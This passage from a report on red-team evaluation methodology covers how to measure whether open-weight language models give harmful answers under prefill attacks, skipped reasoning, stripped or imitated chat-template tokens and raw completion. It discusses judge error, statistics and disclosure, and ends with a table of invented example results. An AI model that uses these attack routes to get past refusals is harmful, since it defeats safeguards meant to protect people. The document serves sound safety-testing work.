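If the best prefill works on 60% of requests and the average one on 15%, the sensitivity is 0.75, and a tester who picked an average prefill would miss most of the requests that the best one works on. Union coverage is the same idea as the any-strategy rate. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the any-strategy rate was about 43 points above the rate for the best single strategy, so if a developer fixed only that strategy, the others would still work on about 43% of requests.

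### What the judge reads and how it labels

The judge should not see the prefill, because it may score the testers' words as the model's. With a long prefill that contains part of a harmful answer, almost every model would then fail. Hiding the prefill can make replies harder to judge, since a reply may start in the middle of a sentence and the judge may not recognise what a list of quantities refers to. Checking some of the unflagged replies by hand would show how often this happens. Struppek and colleagues also ran an automatic clean-up on the replies before judging them, since some prefills deliberately scramble the text. The report should describe any such step.

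Harmful text in the reasoning stage should count even when a refusal follows, but the judge should score the reasoning and the final answer separately, so that a company that hides the reasoning from its customers can use the final-answer score. The report should also give the maximum reply length and the number of replies that reached it. Many of gpt-oss-120b's replies to the tailored prefill reached the 4,096-token limit, and with a shorter limit a judge might see only the preamble.

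Off-topic replies need their own label, because a search for refusal phrases counts them as successful attacks and a judge model counts them as refusals. The StrongREJECT instructions, for example, require the judge to count a reply with no relevant content as a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, its success rate was 96.0% when measured by refusal phrases and 2.7% when measured by a Qwen3 judge with the StrongREJECT instructions. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

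A fair test suite would label each output as refused, harmful or other. "Other" would include translations, invented quiz questions, gibberish and harmless answers to a different question. This label matters most for raw-completion inputs.

### Combining judges

Two judges can disagree because one is wrong or because they apply different standards. Struppek and colleagues count a reply as harmful only if both judges flag it. Suppose each judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies and misses 10% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both flags cuts false alarms to 1% but raises misses to 19%, while accepting a flag from either judge cuts misses to 1% but raises false alarms to 19%.

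False alarms matter much more when a test allows many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the chance of at least one false alarm in 115 tries is 1 − 0.99¹¹⁵, or about 69%, so a model that never gave a harmful answer would get a success rate of about 69%. Requiring two such judges with independent errors to agree would reduce this to about 1%, which is a strong reason to require agreement when many tries are allowed.

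Judge models' errors are unlikely to be independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judge models with human labels on 6,642 replies from four open-weight models. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When three judges mislabeled a reply, the fourth usually did too. Agreement between judges is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent, and a report should give each judge's rate as well as the combined one.

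The same study found that judges were right only slightly more than half the time on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. This probably overstates how often they fail in a full test, because human labelers saw only replies that another judge had already flagged, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Also, none of the five attacks was a prefill. But the finding still matters, because flagged replies are the ones counted as successes in an attack success rate. On one model, an attack that sends thousands of slightly altered copies of a request had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

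Their correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision

With a reported rate of 50% and a judge's precision of 60%, the corrected rate is 30%. This assumes each request has one flagged reply. If a request has three flagged replies and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is really harmful rises from 60% to 94%. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first, though this helps less if the judge makes the same mistake on all of them.

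### The judge's instructions

The exact instructions to the judge can change the result by as much as a real difference between models. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the same instructions and had one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, apply them all to the same replies from six models, each given 400 HarmBench requests. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure moved the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

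Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't show which version was right. Changing the wording moved the rates by 39.6 points on copyright requests, but by only 4.3 on chemical and biological requests and 3.5 on cybercrime. A suite about weapons may be less sensitive to wording than the headline figure implies, although Zhang tested ordinary requests, and prefilled replies may be harder to grade. A report can easily publish its grading instructions, and scoring the same replies with a second version would show readers how much the wording matters for that test.

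The judge also fails to give a usable verdict on some replies. In Zhang's study this happened 4.6% of the time, and the main analysis left those replies out. A report should count them because they may be the strangest ones, and strange replies are more common without a chat template.

### Checking judges by hand

People should label a sample of replies from every condition, without knowing which condition or model each reply came from. The sample has to include replies that the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because checking only flagged replies measures false alarms but not misses.

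*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) is a useful model for such a check, though its error rates can mislead. Two safety experts labeled a random sample of 270 replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.692 (zero is chance-level agreement and one is perfect agreement). Compared with their labels, the judge missed 26 harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 10 harmless ones. The paper gives these as error rates of 9.6% and 3.7%, but both are shares of all 270 replies. The judge's precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 of the replies were harmful and 75 were not, so it missed about 13% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones.

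The difference matters when testers carry the error rates over to another condition. The measured rate follows from

measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

where the hit rate is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. With a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 13%, a default condition with a true rate of 1% would measure 13.7%, and a prefill condition with a true rate of 90% would measure 79.6%. A real gap of 89 points would look like 66. The judge would make the default condition look worse than it is and the prefill look less effective.

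The correction only works if testers know the error rates in each condition, not just the judge's overall accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is right 80% of the time on each of two systems, both with a true rate of 50%. It reports 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of error on each.

Human labelers also need written rules. The labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and anything from partial compliance upwards counted as harmful. They rated willingness to help, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. This rule is sensible for measuring refusals, but the ratings don't show whether the answers would be useful, and the scale has no level for replies unrelated to the request.

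### Harmless requests and capability

Testers should also run every condition on harmless requests, ideally pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on a related subject. Otherwise, a model that refuses whenever its turn already contains text would get a perfect score under prefills. The prefill rows should also include the abandonment rate, or how often the model drops the supplied text. If the model answers only half of the harmless requests in the raw-completion row, where it runs without its template, a low rate of harmful answers may just mean that it often fails to answer at all.

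A capability check measures the quality of a model's answers. Testers can put questions with known answers through the same inputs, as Struppek and colleagues did with mathematics and science questions. The uncensored model that wrote most of their prefills often failed to produce usable ones for mathematics, a problem other testers should expect, so they used GPT-5 Mini for the harmless questions and checked a sample by hand. The two sets of prefills therefore came from different models, which could account for a small part of any difference in quality.

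These questions should be scored by average accuracy per try, not by whether any of 115 tries succeeds, because a user who gets several different answers to a technical question usually can't tell which is correct. The same is true of harmful questions, where a user can discard refusals at a glance but not confident mistakes. A 115-try success rate therefore measures what someone could get if they could recognise a good answer.

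Judge scores are a poor substitute for this check. The StrongREJECT instructions ask how specific and how convincing a reply is, each from 1 to 5, and Nguyen and colleagues give the combined score as

score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

for a reply that isn't a refusal. A reply with 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 0.875. A detailed recipe that doesn't work can score just as well as one that does. The instructions also tell the judge to choose the higher number when in doubt. Only experts can check whether dangerous answers are correct, and few teams will be able to do this for more than a small sample. Questions from harmless parts of the same sciences are the next best thing.

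### Uncertainty

Zero successes on 179 requests are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.7% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − r)¹⁷⁹, which falls to 5% at that limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests with no successes.

A model that refuses all 20,585 attempts on 179 requests may still answer a kind of request that the set leaves out, and more tries on the same requests would not reveal this. Repeated tries only help estimate how often each request in the set succeeds, and that estimate is uncertain too. If a request fails 115 times, its chance of success per try could still be 2.6%. At that rate, a user who tried 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed.

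Comparisons between models are less precise still. With 179 requests and rates near 50%, a difference of less than about ten points between two models could easily be chance. Testing both models on the same requests allows a more sensitive comparison, but only if the testers keep the result for each request. They should repeat the whole run at least once, since 115 replies within one run don't show how much a fresh run would differ.

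These calculations assume that the requests are a random sample from some larger population, which is not true of any test set. The intervals show how much chance could have moved the result, but they don't address the larger question of whether the requests resemble what people would really ask.

### Disclosure

Anyone with the weights should be able to repeat the test, which requires the following details.

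- The exact template and the token numbers of at least one complete input for each condition, because the same text can reach the model as a control token or as ordinary pieces.
- The system prompt, or a statement that there was none, because safety instructions in it can lower the rate.
- The sampling settings, such as temperature, and the reasoning effort where the model has such a setting. In the repeated sampling by Chouldechova and colleagues, higher temperatures greatly raised the success rate for 49 tries.
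- The precision of the weights, since an outside tester may run a compressed copy and the developer the full version.
- The name and version of the software, which may apply default settings that the tester never chose.
- The judge models, their instructions and the threshold for success.

Nguyen and colleagues add several records that testers tend to discard, such as failed calls, retries and the order of the attempts. They also ask testers to use different models to guide and score an attack, because an attack can become tuned to a particular judge. They did not manage this themselves, since they used Qwen3-30B both to help build some of their attacks and to judge the results.

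The one reasonable exception to full disclosure is the text of a model-specific prefill. A developer can publish its generic prefills, which are common knowledge, and describe the model-specific one only by its type, its length and the hours spent writing it. It could give the text to outside testers who want to repeat the result. This slows independent checking, but the public can already learn what it needs to know about the model from the success rate.

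### An example of the reporting page

The table below shows invented figures for an imaginary model with a reasoning stage. The public set has 179 requests and the held-out set has 100. Each condition gets 115 tries per request. The testers chose five wordings for each prefill condition using separate development requests, and the first five tries use each wording once. The figures for five and 115 tries are the share of requests with at least one harmful answer. Brackets show 95% intervals. Two judges had to agree on every harmful label, and harmful text in the reasoning stage counted.

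The table has no overall score. Combining several tests into one index, as Artificial Analysis does, is useful for ranking many models, but an average of these rows would depend mainly on which rows the testers chose to include. The first five-try column averages 26%, which is not the rate that any particular user of this model would face.

| Condition | All replies: refused / harmful / other | Public set, 5 tries | Held-out set, 5 tries | Public set, 115 tries | Harmless requests answered | Science questions correct |
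|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 98.9 / 0.4 / 0.7% | 1.7% (0.6–4.8) | 2% | 7.8% | 97% | 94% |
| Reasoning skipped, no prefill | 94.6 / 4.1 / 1.3% | 11.7% (7.8–17.3) | 13% | 27.9% | 96% | 71% |
| Generic prefill, reasoning stage | 97.2 / 1.6 / 1.2% | 5.0% (2.7–9.3) | 6% | 17.3% | 96% | 93% |
| Generic prefill, final answer | 84.3 / 14.0 / 1.7% | 32.4% (26.0–39.6) | 35% | 58.1% | 97% | 66% |
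| Request-specific prefill, reasoning stage | 91.5 / 7.2 / 1.3% | 19.0% (13.9–25.4) | 22% | 39.7% | 95% | 91% |
| Request-specific prefill, final answer | 36.4 / 61.0 / 2.6% | 82.1% (75.9–87.0) | 84% | 96.1% | 95% | 58% |
| Model-specific prefill, one person, 8 hours | 23.9 / 74.0 / 2.1% | 91.1% (86.0–94.4) | 89% | 98.9% | 94% | 90% |
| No role markers | 83.0 / 5.5 / 11.5% | 15.1% (10.6–21.1) | 16% | 36.9% | 88% | 85% |
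| No end-of-turn tokens | 96.4 / 2.0 / 1.6% | 6.1% (3.5–10.7) | 7% | 19.0% | 95% | 93% |
| Raw completion | 41.0 / 12.0 / 47.0% | 27.4% (21.4–34.3) | 29% | 60.9% | 51% | 44% |
| Imitated role tokens, real control tokens | 89.9 / 8.3 / 1.8% | 21.2% (15.9–27.8) | 24% | 45.3% | 93% | 90% |
| Imitated role tokens, ordinary text | 97.9 / 0.8 / 1.3% | 2.8% (1.2–6.4) | 3% | 9.5% | 94% | 92% |
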